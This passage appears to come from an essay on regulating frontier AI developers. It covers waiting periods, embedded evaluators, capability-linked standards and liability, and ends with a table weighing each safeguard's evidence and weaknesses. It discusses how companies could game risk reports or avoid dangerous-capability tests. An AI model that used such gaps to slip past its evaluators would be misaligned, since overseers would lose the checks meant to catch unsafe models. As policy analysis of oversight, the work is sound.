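- **Testing and audit:** a government body or an approved third party tests the models, and the authorities can stop a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators:** independent people check the safeguards with access close to an employee's.
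- **A waiting period:** a company waits roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator can extend the wait.
- **Standards that rise with capability:** the regulator can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level without matching safety and security.

Standards that rise with capability amount to an if-then framework with a public authority as the judge. A developer could no longer avoid a finding by rewriting its policy or dismissing the evaluator. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with the safety law. That liability would keep L, the developer's own loss from an undeclared dangerous model, from falling when a company follows the letter of the rules.

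Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies enough. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and he points out that Anthropic itself wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53. A regulator could reject bad reports, but to recognise them it would need staff from the same small pool as the evaluators. Companies would also try to influence the law's thresholds. Anthropic, a leading developer with an established safety programme, might find some of the rules easier to meet than its rivals would, although the waiting period should constrain the leading developer first.

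None of this is law yet, and it may not be soon. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay. Common rules would probably reduce more of the distortions than any other feature here, but one company can't adopt them alone.

| Feature | Distortion it addresses | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety buffer | Late or slightly weak tests | Google DeepMind acted on an alert level in 2025, while Anthropic dropped its buffer in 2024 | Gives a developer more reason to avoid testing |
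| "Cannot rule out" is enough | Not looking for the capability | Precautionary action by Anthropic and OpenAI | Too expensive when tests can't clear any model and the duties are heavy |
| Duties that rise in steps | Avoiding tests, shading results | Mainly theory | Needs partial safeguards that work |
| Risk Reports | Shading the assessment to avoid a halt | Anthropic worsened two ratings and disclosed a classifier gap in August 2026 | May change no decisions |
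| Dated, achievable goals | Loss of urgency when safeguards are out of reach | Anthropic met most goals, postponed one and retired one partly unfinished | Deadlines don't follow the danger, and Anthropic marks its own work |
| External review | Generous reading of evidence | METR found faults in Anthropic's reasoning, and corrections accompanied its reviews | The company chooses the reviewer |
| Embedded evaluators | Weak elicitation that outsiders can't see | Six METR staff at Anthropic since October 2026 | Redactions, and access that the company can withdraw |
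| Protected channels for staff | Concealment | Little direct evidence | Few people report a borderline judgement |
| Stage reviews and safety cases | Pressure just before launch | OpenAI restricted Astra about four weeks before release | Early evidence is thin, and the developer writes the case |
| Fixed waiting period | Avoiding bad results to save time | Anthropic's 14-day trial | Disputes over which models count |
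| Promise to match safeguards | Competition that lowers standards | Little so far | Anthropic judges the cost, and everyone may wait for others |
| Common legal rules | Loss of business to rivals, rewriting of policies | Theory, and the Gujarat trial for independent judges | Needs a skilled regulator and political support |
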